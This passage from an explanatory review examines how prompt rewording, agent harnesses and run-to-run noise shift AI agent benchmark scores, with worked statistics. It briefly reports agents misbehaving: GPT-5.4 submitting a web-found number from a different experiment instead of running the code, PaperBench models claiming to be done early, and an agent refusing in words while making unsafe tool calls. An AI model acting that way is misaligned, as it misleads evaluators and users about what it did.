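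They point out that Sonnet was one task ahead of Haiku with three of the harnesses but three tasks ahead with the few-shot agent. This could be an interaction, in which the same examples harmed Haiku but not Sonnet. However, the gap widened by only two tasks, and two tasks also changed when the researchers repeated a cell.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that the choice of harness accounts for 2.9% of the variation in results and the choice of model for 0.8%. Most of the harness's share comes from ReAct's low scores. Without ReAct, the figures from the same table are about 0.3% for the harness and 0.9% for the model, so the comparison gives no reason to think that switching between tool-calling and few-shot matters more than switching models.

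Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leak makes the few-shot scores harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues found it in the airline file, but this comparison used retail tasks, and neither team reports checking the retail examples for test tasks. The few-shot agent never beat the tool-calling agent, so its scores show no visible sign of inflation. But the comparison can't rule out that a leak raised the few-shot agent's score while some other feature of the prompt lowered it.

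The two harnesses may differ in more than their examples. Zhang and colleagues found that τ-bench's harnesses handle errors differently without notifying the user. The tool-calling harness carries out only the first request when a model requests several tools at once, and it ends the run when a request is malformed. ReAct lets the agent continue after a malformed request. They don't say how the few-shot harness behaves in these cases. To isolate the effect of the examples, an evaluator would have to run the few-shot harness twice on the same tasks, once with a checked example file and once with an empty one.

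## Changing the wording but not the task

Even when a prompt has no worked examples, the evaluator has to choose one of many phrasings with the same meaning. A customer makes the same kind of choice when writing "cancel my subscription" rather than "end my plan". Researchers measure the effect of that choice in several ways, and the same results can look very different depending on the measure.

### Four measures and a small example

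Suppose an agent attempts five tasks under an original wording and three rewordings. In the table, 1 is a success and 0 a failure.

| Task | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Share of wordings solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 55% |

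Let *S*ᵢ be the score under wording *i*, *S*₀ the score under the original wording, S̄ the mean of all *n* scores, and *A*(*q*) the share of wordings under which the agent solves task *q*.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | max *S*ᵢ − min *S*ᵢ | 20 points |
| Standard deviation of the scores | √[ Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − S̄)² / (*n* − 1) ] | 10 points |
| Ratio of reworded to original success | (mean of the reworded scores) / *S*₀ | 53.3 / 60 = 0.89 |
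| Flip share | share of tasks with 0 < *A*(*q*) < 1 | 3 of 5, or 60% |

Without rewording 3, all three remaining scores are 60%, so the range and standard deviation are zero and the ratio is exactly 1. Yet tasks B, C and D still succeed under some wordings and fail under others. The first three measures don't reflect this because they use only the column totals, where a newly solved task cancels a newly failed one.

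The flip share grows with the number of wordings. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of solving a task under each wording, the task would flip 18% of the time with two wordings and 65% of the time with ten. The range also grows with more wordings, so neither measure is comparable between studies that used different numbers of them.

### Equal averages, different profiles

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, base their analysis on what they call the accessibility of a question, *A*(*q*). They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six benchmarks, discarded near-copies, and kept only rewordings that other models judged to have the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. For each benchmark, 18 to 21 models then answered each question, typically in 7 to 10 wordings.

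For the median model, the flip share was 55% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was between 20% and 24% on two sets of mathematics problems and on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. A low flip share can mean that a model fails consistently. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the median model's share was 6% because most models failed most questions however they were phrased.

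Some answers switch between correct and incorrect even when the wording stays the same, but usually fewer than when it changes. For Qwen3 8B, for example, repeated answers to the same TruthfulQA wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for answers to different wordings.

Averages also hide differences between models. Imagine one model that solves half of its tasks under every wording and another that solves every task under half of the wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries two random wordings of a task, the first model succeeds at least once on 50% of tasks and both times on 50%. For the second model, the figures are 75% and 25%. Faghih and colleagues define these quantities for *k* wordings, averaging over tasks:

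Access@*k* = mean of 1 − (1 − *A*(*q*))ᵏ

Reliable@*k* = mean of *A*(*q*)ᵏ

Access@*k* matters when someone can check the result, for example by running a test suite, and easily retry, while Reliable@*k* matters when a failure might go unnoticed.

On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other across all wordings, but LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B also had nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

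Faghih and colleagues emphasise how common such reversals are. Among 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points, the two measures ranked 53% in opposite orders. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average (1 − (1 − *a*)² + *a*² = 2*a*). Two models with equal averages must therefore either tie on both measures or rank in opposite orders. The size of the gap between the models on each measure is more informative, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

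### Did the wording change the answers or the scoring?

Much of the concern about wording comes from studies of older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators and spacing, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. They found that both scores and rankings changed, and called for evaluating models with many prompts and summarising the results in a way that suits the intended use.

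Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scorer compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without reading a reply. A new template can shift those probabilities even if the model would have given the same answer, for instance by making it more likely to begin with a full sentence. Hua and colleagues compared this method with having a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each reply and judge whether it matched the correct answer.

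On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% with the usual scorer, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which for *K* models is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. A value of 1 means identical rankings. They averaged it over all pairs of templates. In a separate check, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

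| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scorer | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH correlations cover all seven models, and the others cover the same four open models. On MATH, the usual scorer already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, so replacing it made almost no difference. This supports the argument that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. The faulty scorers that Cheng, Pushkin and their respective colleagues found when testing worked examples also support it.

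The last column, however, shows that many answers did change. By human judgement, 27% of questions across the six benchmarks flipped. Hua and colleagues interpret the 73% that did not as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is fair for averages but too strong for individual questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, nearly half flipped, and the ranking of the four open models was still unstable with the judge. With all seven models, the correlation there rises to 0.90, probably because the added models were clearly stronger and stayed at the top.

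NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) also found small effects on averages, with standard deviations across prompts mostly below 2 points. Even that much variation can matter in a close comparison. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of 12 prompts will differ by about 6.5 points on average.

These studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline figures. The 76 points are the largest difference found for an older model, whereas a standard deviation describes the typical spread. Hua and colleagues did not rescore the experiment by Sclar and colleagues, so nobody knows how much of the 76 points came from the scoring. For newer models with a sound scorer, average scores seem fairly stable across wordings, and Faghih and colleagues found that a single wording ranks models in nearly the same order as an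 average over many. Scores on individual tasks are much less stable. In the two newer experiments, Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format around a question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself.

Agent benchmarks that check a final state avoid some of the problems of scoring prose, but a harness can still reject a sensible action because of its format, as happened to GPT-4o on ALFWorld.

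### Rewording complete agent tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which require finding answers with web searches, files and code, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. GPT-4o wrote five variants of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also used this style in later messages.

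They measured prompt robustness by the ratio

*R* = min(Acc(reworded) / Acc(original), 1).

A model's robustness score is capped at 1, so a rewording can lower it, but an improvement can't raise it above 1. The ratio also depends on the agent's starting performance. A loss of 10 percentage points gives 0.89 for an agent that began at 90% and 0.50 for one that began at 20%.

When tasks were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Newer models were generally only modestly more robust. The models differed more in how well they handled rewording than in how well they handled simulated tool failures or changes to data formats, which gave most of them little trouble. One task on τ-bench is worth 3.8 points, so small differences between models' scores on it mean little.

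The variants mixed rewording with typing mistakes, and some changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variant mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which is easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. The protocol removes leftover formatting and very short variants but does not check that the meaning has stayed the same. Gains on easier variants could therefore hide losses on other variants.

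*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects in penetration testing, the authorised search for weaknesses in a computer system. Its benchmark divides the work into stages, such as choosing which weakness to try next, and compares a model's output at each stage with an expert's. The researchers reworded each prompt template once and tested three models, making 24 comparisons. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by 0.032 on average and by 0.16 at most.

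A change of 0.032 would be minor for a model that scores 0.9, but it would be about an eighth of the average score at two of the stages, where nine models averaged only about 0.25. The test used one paraphrase per template, so it can't show how much scores would vary across many possible wordings. It also covered the stages separately and provides no evidence on whether a change at one stage affects the next.

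### Rewording requests and tool descriptions

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools as well as the user's request. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reworded each separately in 199 tasks from five tool-use benchmarks. In each task, the model has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, and a rule-based scorer checks the call. They tested 21 models, mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at temperature 0.

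| Change | Average change over 21 models (points) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing mistakes in the request | −7.7 | −13.1 | none |
| Reworded request | −2.1 | −8.5 | +1.0 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | −0.3 | −4.5 | +1.5 |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | −0.7 | −5.0 | +1.5 |

For a single model, the 95% interval around each change in accuracy is about 9 points either way. The largest drop from rewording the request, for OpenAI's o4-mini, is just within that margin. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if each condition had used a different set of tasks. Comparing each task with its own reworded version would probably narrow them, since most outcomes are the same under both wordings. Rewording the request lowered accuracy for 18 of the 21 models, which suggests a small real effect. Rewording the tool descriptions had no consistent effect.

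Zhou and colleagues had a model rate how well altered texts kept the meaning of the originals, using about 50 pairs for each type of change. On a scale from 1 to 5, reworded requests averaged 5.00, tool descriptions 4.98 and parameter descriptions 4.72. One rewording replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure", which is a different quantity. Some typing mistakes altered the names of a patient and a doctor, making the correct value to enter unclear. Typing mistakes reduced these models' accuracy more than three times as much as rewording did, so typing mistakes may also account for part of the losses that Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA.

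Earlier studies reported larger effects. Zhou and colleagues cite Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), who found drops of 13% to 19% on BFCL after rewording requests or changing the set of tools. Many of the errors were mismatched parameter values. If a scorer accepts only one particular string and the reworded request leads the model to enter a synonym, part of that drop could be a scoring effect like the one Hua and colleagues describe. Zhou and colleagues also cite Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that the wording of a tool's description could change how often models used it by a factor of ten. Choosing a different tool lowers accuracy only if that tool is wrong for the task.

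*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared changes at four points in a tool call. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks with 16 simulated tools. Without changes, the models solved 97.9% of the tasks on average.

| What changed | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8 |
| The user's request | 77.3 |
| Errors and other conditions while the tool runs | 68.8 |
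| The output that the tool returns | 45.5 |

Altered tool outputs lowered performance the most for every model, but this is mostly not an effect of wording, because many of the alterations removed evidence or added competing values. In the hardest type, where parts of the output were missing, models succeeded 14.2% of the time. A person checked 60 of these cases and found that the answer was at least partly recoverable from the output in all of the mild ones but only 35% of the severe ones. Some of the reworded requests also left out information or contradicted themselves.

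The changes to tool names and descriptions come closest to pure rewording. Success was 92.7% with more abstract descriptions and 93.0% with altered names. The severe versions replaced readable names with internal codes, which also removed information. When Zheng and colleagues added explanatory aliases beside the altered names, GPT-5.4-mini went from completing 21 of 30 sampled tasks to completing all 30, so it could evidently do these tasks once it knew what the tools were.

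### Polite, urgent and authoritative requests

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) varied the social framing of requests in Korean, where politeness and rank are built into the language. The study used 52 pairs of requests on related topics, one harmful and one harmless in each pair. Each request had a neutral version and five others made by adding a fixed prefix. Three Qwen3 models attempted every version three times in simulated environments, with up to four tool calls per attempt.

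| Form of the request | Unsafe actions, 8B / 14B / 32B (%) | Harmless tasks completed, 8B / 14B / 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 / 1.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 10.9 / 55.1 |
| Honorific | 1.9 / 3.2 / 1.9 | 67.3 / 26.3 / 59.0 |
| Indirect | 1.9 / 2.6 / 2.6 | 36.5 / 25.6 / 52.6 |
| Claims authority | 1.9 / 6.4 / 5.1 | 78.8 / 24.4 / 63.5 |
| Urgent | 5.8 / 10.3 / 15.4 | 64.1 / 32.7 / 29.5 |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6 / 4.5 / 6.4 | 94.2 / 39.7 / 42.3 |

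All three models took unsafe actions most often when the request was worded urgently. The 32B model did so in 24 of 156 attempts with urgent wording, compared with 8 with neutral wording. But the urgent and authoritative prefixes also told the agent to skip procedural checks, so they changed the request as well as its tone. The harness also gave the model a label naming the form of each harmful request. When Kim removed the instruction to skip checks and compared the prefixes with neutral ones of similar length, unsafe actions were still more frequent with urgent wording, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

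Without tools, the models gave no unsafe responses in any form. That result relies on a scorer that looks for phrases that signal refusal or compliance, and it doesn't show that the models would act safely with tools. In one of Kim's examples, the agent refuses in words but makes the unsafe tool calls anyway.

The effects on harmless tasks were much larger. The 8B model's completion rate ranged from 11.5% to 94.2% depending on the wording. The 32B model completed far more tasks than the 8B model when the request was neutral, but the 8B model had the higher average over all six forms, 58.8% against 50.3%. The effect of wording therefore depended strongly on the model, though the cause is unclear. Some prefixes may have pushed the 8B model to act instead of asking for confirmation, but the honorific prefix, meant only to make the request more polite, also raised its completion rate to 67.3%.

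Kim also ran four of the forms in a follow-up test and counted the harmful tasks on which the 32B model acted unsafely at least once. It did so on 12 of the 52 tasks with the most effective single form and on 21 across all four. Some of the additional nine could have come from extra attempts, since the four forms together allowed 12 attempts per task instead of three. Kim leaves a comparison with equal numbers of attempts to later work.

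### When a small difference grows

A reworded instruction is part of the input at every step, so it can affect each choice directly. It can also affect later choices indirectly, for example by changing the first search query. The agent then gets different results, which stay in its history for the rest of the run and may lead it to follow a different plan even if the wording has no further direct effect.

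A rewording does less harm to an agent that can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the rewording adds a 1% risk, independently at each of 20 steps, of a mistake that will make the agent fail the task unless repaired. The chance of avoiding all such mistakes is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five of them, its chance of avoiding failure rises to 0.998²⁰, or about 96%. The same rewording could therefore eliminate about 18% of one agent's successes but only 4% of another's.

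Rabanser and colleagues suggest that accumulating mistakes explain why rewording did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can choose a different search strategy and move further from the answer, whereas τ-bench offers few valid sequences of actions. They didn't test this explanation, and the two benchmarks also used different harnesses. If mistakes accumulate, rewording should hurt most on GAIA's hardest tasks, which need at least six steps. The evidence on this is ambiguous because the paper's main text reports no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty, but a figure caption makes an exception for prompt robustness without saying whether it rises or falls with difficulty.

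There is more direct evidence that one error can cause another within a single tool call. After altering tool names and descriptions, Zheng and colleagues traced 35% of the failures to a stage before the visible error. For example, a model might choose the wrong tool and then fill in the wrong parameters. In a sample of 28 such chains, drawn from all the types of change they tested, they judged that correcting the first error would have prevented the failure in 23. This evidence doesn't extend to a run of 20 or 30 actions.

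Evidence that models recover from errors comes mainly from errors that the harness reports. In another part of their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues returned an error message after the model's first tool call and gave the model a second turn. The models often recovered, but average accuracy was about 37%, compared with 66% without the error. In nearly half of its failures, one model didn't make another call. A misread instruction may be harder to correct, because a search for the wrong thing can run without producing an error message.

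None of these experiments followed a reworded instruction through a long run. An evaluator could do so by using the reworded prompt for the first step only and the original for the rest. If the success rate fell as much as it does when the agent gets the reworded prompt at every step, the agent's choice at the first step would be responsible. If the success rate matched that of the original prompt, either the agent had corrected the early difference or the rewording had caused harm at later steps. A third condition, with the original prompt for the first step and the reworded one afterwards, would help to distinguish those two cases.

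## Telling a prompt effect from chance and from the rest of the harness

A new prompt can change an agent's score, but so can running the old prompt a second time. An evaluator who runs each prompt only once cannot separate the two effects.

### Running the same prompt twice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. The study tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings per model. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

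The widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, occurred at temperature 0, where rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which token the model picks. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness. It also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a small difference in the model's output was enough to change the result. Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, and the two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. A reworded instruction could easily have produced the same split, and an evaluator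 who saw only one run per wording would have attributed the failure to the wording.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its average score does. With the second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in a typical run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. The outcome therefore varied on 37% of the tasks even though the prompt stayed the same. Without this baseline, it is hard to interpret the share of an agent's tasks whose outcome changes between paraphrases.

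Two runs of the same agent with the same prompt and harness can differ by a statistically significant amount. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped. Each agent could run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix. GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50% of 54 systems in its first run, 35% in an unchanged second run (p = 0.039) and 46% in a third. The share of systems that it both fixed and explained correctly fell from 43% to 22% (p = 0.003), then rose to 31%.

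The study includes twelve such tests of unchanged reruns, so one p-value of 0.003 could be due to chance, but that would be unusual. Something may instead have affected the whole second run, such as a change at the company hosting the model. The usual formulas would then understate the noise, because they treat each task as an independent draw. Alternating between the two prompts, instead of running them a week apart, gives some protection against this.

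### The standard error of a difference

Suppose an evaluator tries prompts A and B once on each of *N* tasks, and they solve shares *p*ᴀ and *p*ʙ. If the two prompts had different, randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

SE(unpaired) = √[ (*p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ) + *p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ)) / *N* ].

An evaluator would normally give both prompts the same tasks, which allows a paired comparison. Let *g* be the share of tasks that only B solves (gains) and *l* the share that only A solves (losses). On each task the difference is then 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is *g* − *l* and the mean of its square is *g* + *l*, so

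SE(paired) = √[ (*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²) / *N* ].

Tasks that both prompts solve, or that both fail, add nothing to the paired error. They do add to the unpaired error, because one prompt might have been given easier tasks than the other. Pairing therefore helps most when the tasks differ a lot in difficulty and few of them have different outcomes under the two prompts.

For small samples, the exact McNemar test is safer than a standard error. It is the sign test applied above to τ-bench, and it counts only the tasks whose outcome changed. In the plain shell, removing SWE-agent's demonstration reduced the number of solved tasks by 11. That drop is significant at the 5% level only if no more than 25 tasks changed outcome, for example 18 losses and 7 gains. With SWE-agent's own interface, the drop of five cannot be significant at that level, because even five losses and no gains would give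 a p-value of 0.0625.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Among the top thirty entries, two adjacent entries typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task. With 61 differing results, the totals would have to be about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, apart for the gap to be significant. None of the 29 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

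### Whether 50, 150 or 500 tasks are enough

Each task has some underlying chance of success under each prompt. Repeated runs estimate that chance more precisely, but they do not add tasks. With *r* runs per prompt on the same *N* tasks, the standard error becomes

SE = √[ (*ω*² + 2*v*/*r*) / *N* ].

Here *v* is the average run-to-run variance on one task, which is *q*(1 − *q*) for a task with success probability *q*, and *ω*² is the variance of the prompt's true effect across tasks, since a new prompt may help on some tasks and hurt on others.

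Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks with the old prompt and 55% with the new one. Let *v* be 0.10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 points over 500 tasks, close to the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Let *ω* be 10 points, an assumed value because few experiments could supply an estimate. With one run per prompt, about 21% of the tasks will change outcome, 13% for the better and 8% for the worse. The last two columns give the chance that the experiment detects the improvement, meaning that the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

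| Tasks | Unpaired error, one run (points) | Paired error, one run | Paired error, five runs | Detected with one paired run | Detected with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 12% | 35% |
| 150 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 27% | 78% |
| 500 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 68% | over 99% |

A single run on 50 tasks is nearly useless for detecting the 5-point effect, because the measured difference must be at least 12.7 points to be significant. Any run that does detect the effect will therefore exaggerate it by a factor of at least two and a half. With 500 tasks, a single paired run detects the effect about two-thirds of the time, compared with 35% for an unpaired run.

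Running 150 tasks five times each is slightly better than running 500 tasks once, but it takes 750 attempts per prompt instead of 500. Using those attempts on 750 different tasks would be better still (85%), because new tasks reduce both terms in the formula, while extra runs reduce only the second. But most benchmarks have a fixed number of tasks, so repeated runs are the only option.

Bjarnason and colleagues give a simpler rule for the number of runs. To detect a difference Δ with 80% probability at the 5% level, each agent needs

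*n* ≥ 2 · [ (1.96 + 0.84) · *σ* / Δ ]²

runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation between whole runs. With 500 tasks and *σ* at 1.5 points, a 5-point difference requires two runs, a 2-point difference nine and a 1-point difference 36. Smaller benchmarks have a larger *σ*. If it grows in the usual way, a 5-point difference requires five runs with 150 tasks and 15 runs with 50. The rule leaves out *ω*², so it answers whether the prompt helps on these particular tasks, not whether it would help on others like them.

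Finding out whether a prompt helps one model more than another takes more tasks than measuring its effect on one model. The comparison is a difference between two differences, so its variance is about twice as large. In the example, detecting a 5-point gap between the effects on two models with 80% probability takes about 1,320 tasks with one run each, compared with about 660 for a 5-point effect on one model.

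### Model, harness, interaction and noise

With the scorer held fixed, the score of model *m* in harness *c* on run *r* can be written as

*S*(*m*, *c*, *r*) = *μ* + *α*(*m*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*m*, *c*) + *ε*(*m*, *c*, *r*).

The constant *μ* is the average over all the models and harnesses in the comparison. The model effect *α*(*m*) is how far a model is above or below that average across all the harnesses, and the harness effect *β*(*c*) is the same for a harness across all the models. The interaction *γ*(*m*, *c*) is whatever is particular to one pairing. The noise *ε* varies from run to run. (An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark has to add terms for the tasks as well.)

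*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides a few numbers for the formula. Agents replicated 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model graded the results against detailed checklists. The first harness, BasicAgent, let the agent decide when it was finished. Most of the models stopped early, either claiming to be done or reporting a problem they could not solve, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The second harness, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop before time ran out, and its prompt encouraged the agent to work piece by piece.

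| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

For o1 and Claude, the average of the four scores is 18.7. Averaged over both harnesses, o1 is 0.1 points above that and Claude 0.1 below. Averaged over both models, IterativeAgent is 1.6 points above and BasicAgent 1.6 below. The interaction adds 4.0 points for o1 with IterativeAgent and for Claude with BasicAgent, and subtracts 4.0 for the other two pairings. The o1 score of 24.4 with IterativeAgent is thus 18.7 + 0.1 + 1.6 + 4.0. In this table, the pairing of model and harness affects the score more than either factor alone, and the ranking of the two models reverses when the harness changes.

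Noise is an unlikely explanation, because each score is an average over three runs per paper and the standard errors are no larger than 0.8 points. But the standard errors seem to cover only variation between runs, so a different set of 20 papers might have given a different result.

### Comparisons of whole harnesses

An even larger interaction occurs on CORE-Bench v1.1, where an agent has to run the code of a published study and answer questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report these scores on its 39 tasks:

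| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100 | 51.3 |
| OpenCode | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| The model developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3 | 94.9 |

Opus solves 19 more tasks than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent and one fewer in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, but that probably matters little, because its scores in Codex CLI stayed between 92.3% and 97.4% across four reasoning settings.

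The logs help explain how such an interaction arises. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the input data pointed to a missing folder. Opus 4.6 noticed and repaired the links. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. The same harness fault led GPT-5.4 to fail the task but added only a few steps for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and in 1% of its Codex CLI runs, although the figures were often unnecessary.

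Equal scores can also hide differences on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the tasks in only one of them. Each harness was run once, so some of these differences would probably have appeared between two runs of the same harness.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Jason Starace, 2026, not the Giulio Starace of PaperBench) is a more systematic comparison of five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was an ordinary ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.

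The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness. These scores leave out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API, which affected about a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two planning harnesses. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Counting them as wrong understates the planning harnesses' accuracy, but leaving them out may overstate it, because the fault occurred when the agent fetched web pages and those questions may have been harder than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

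Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. In a statistical model of all the results, the harness effect did differ between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction. With the faulty attempts excluded, the gaps between the best and worst of three harnesses on the harder questions were 26 points for Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on those questions and 4 on the easier ones. Such a gap can never be negative, and with this many attempts noise alone could produce one of 3 or 4 points. The harness may therefore have had almost no effect on GPT-5.5.

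In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of each of three models in each of three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice per combination. Their results appear to show that the harness matters far more than the model.

| Model | Minimal harness (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
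| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart. From this, the paper calculates that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. The three models were chosen because they had nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, whereas the harnesses were designed to range from bare to elaborate.

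The differences between models in this grid may also be mostly noise. If run-to-run variation was similar to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, three equally good models would have differed about as much as these did. The paper cites as evidence of interaction that the order of two models reversed in six of nine possible cases. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200. The improvement from the minimal to the full harness is less likely to be noise, because it is large and all three models show it.

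The leaderboard analysis by Liu and colleagues covers many more harnesses but has no experimental control. Among models that appeared on SWE-bench Verified with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine harnesses, had a gap of 29.8 points. Five combinations of model and harness appeared more than once, and the median gap for the same combination was 5.4 points.

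The 5.4 points probably reflect real changes to the harness between resubmissions as well as chance, because two identical runs on 500 tasks would usually differ by less than 2 points. One company's agent solved 198, 277 and then 314 tasks with the same model. The two medians also cover different numbers of entries, and a range tends to widen as entries are added. The gap between 15.6 and 5.4 is good evidence that the choice of harness is associated with large differences in score. It does not establish how much of the difference the harness caused, because teams choose their models and harnesses together and put different amounts of work into them.

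Liu and colleagues found interactions here as well. EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Six of nine tests for interactions were significant after correction for multiple testing, though the tests account only for the choice of tasks, not for variation between runs. An additive model with no interaction term still fits 20 of the leaderboard's averages almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.989), but this is weak evidence against interactions because the model has 16 free parameters for 20 numbers.

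### What more tasks cannot fix

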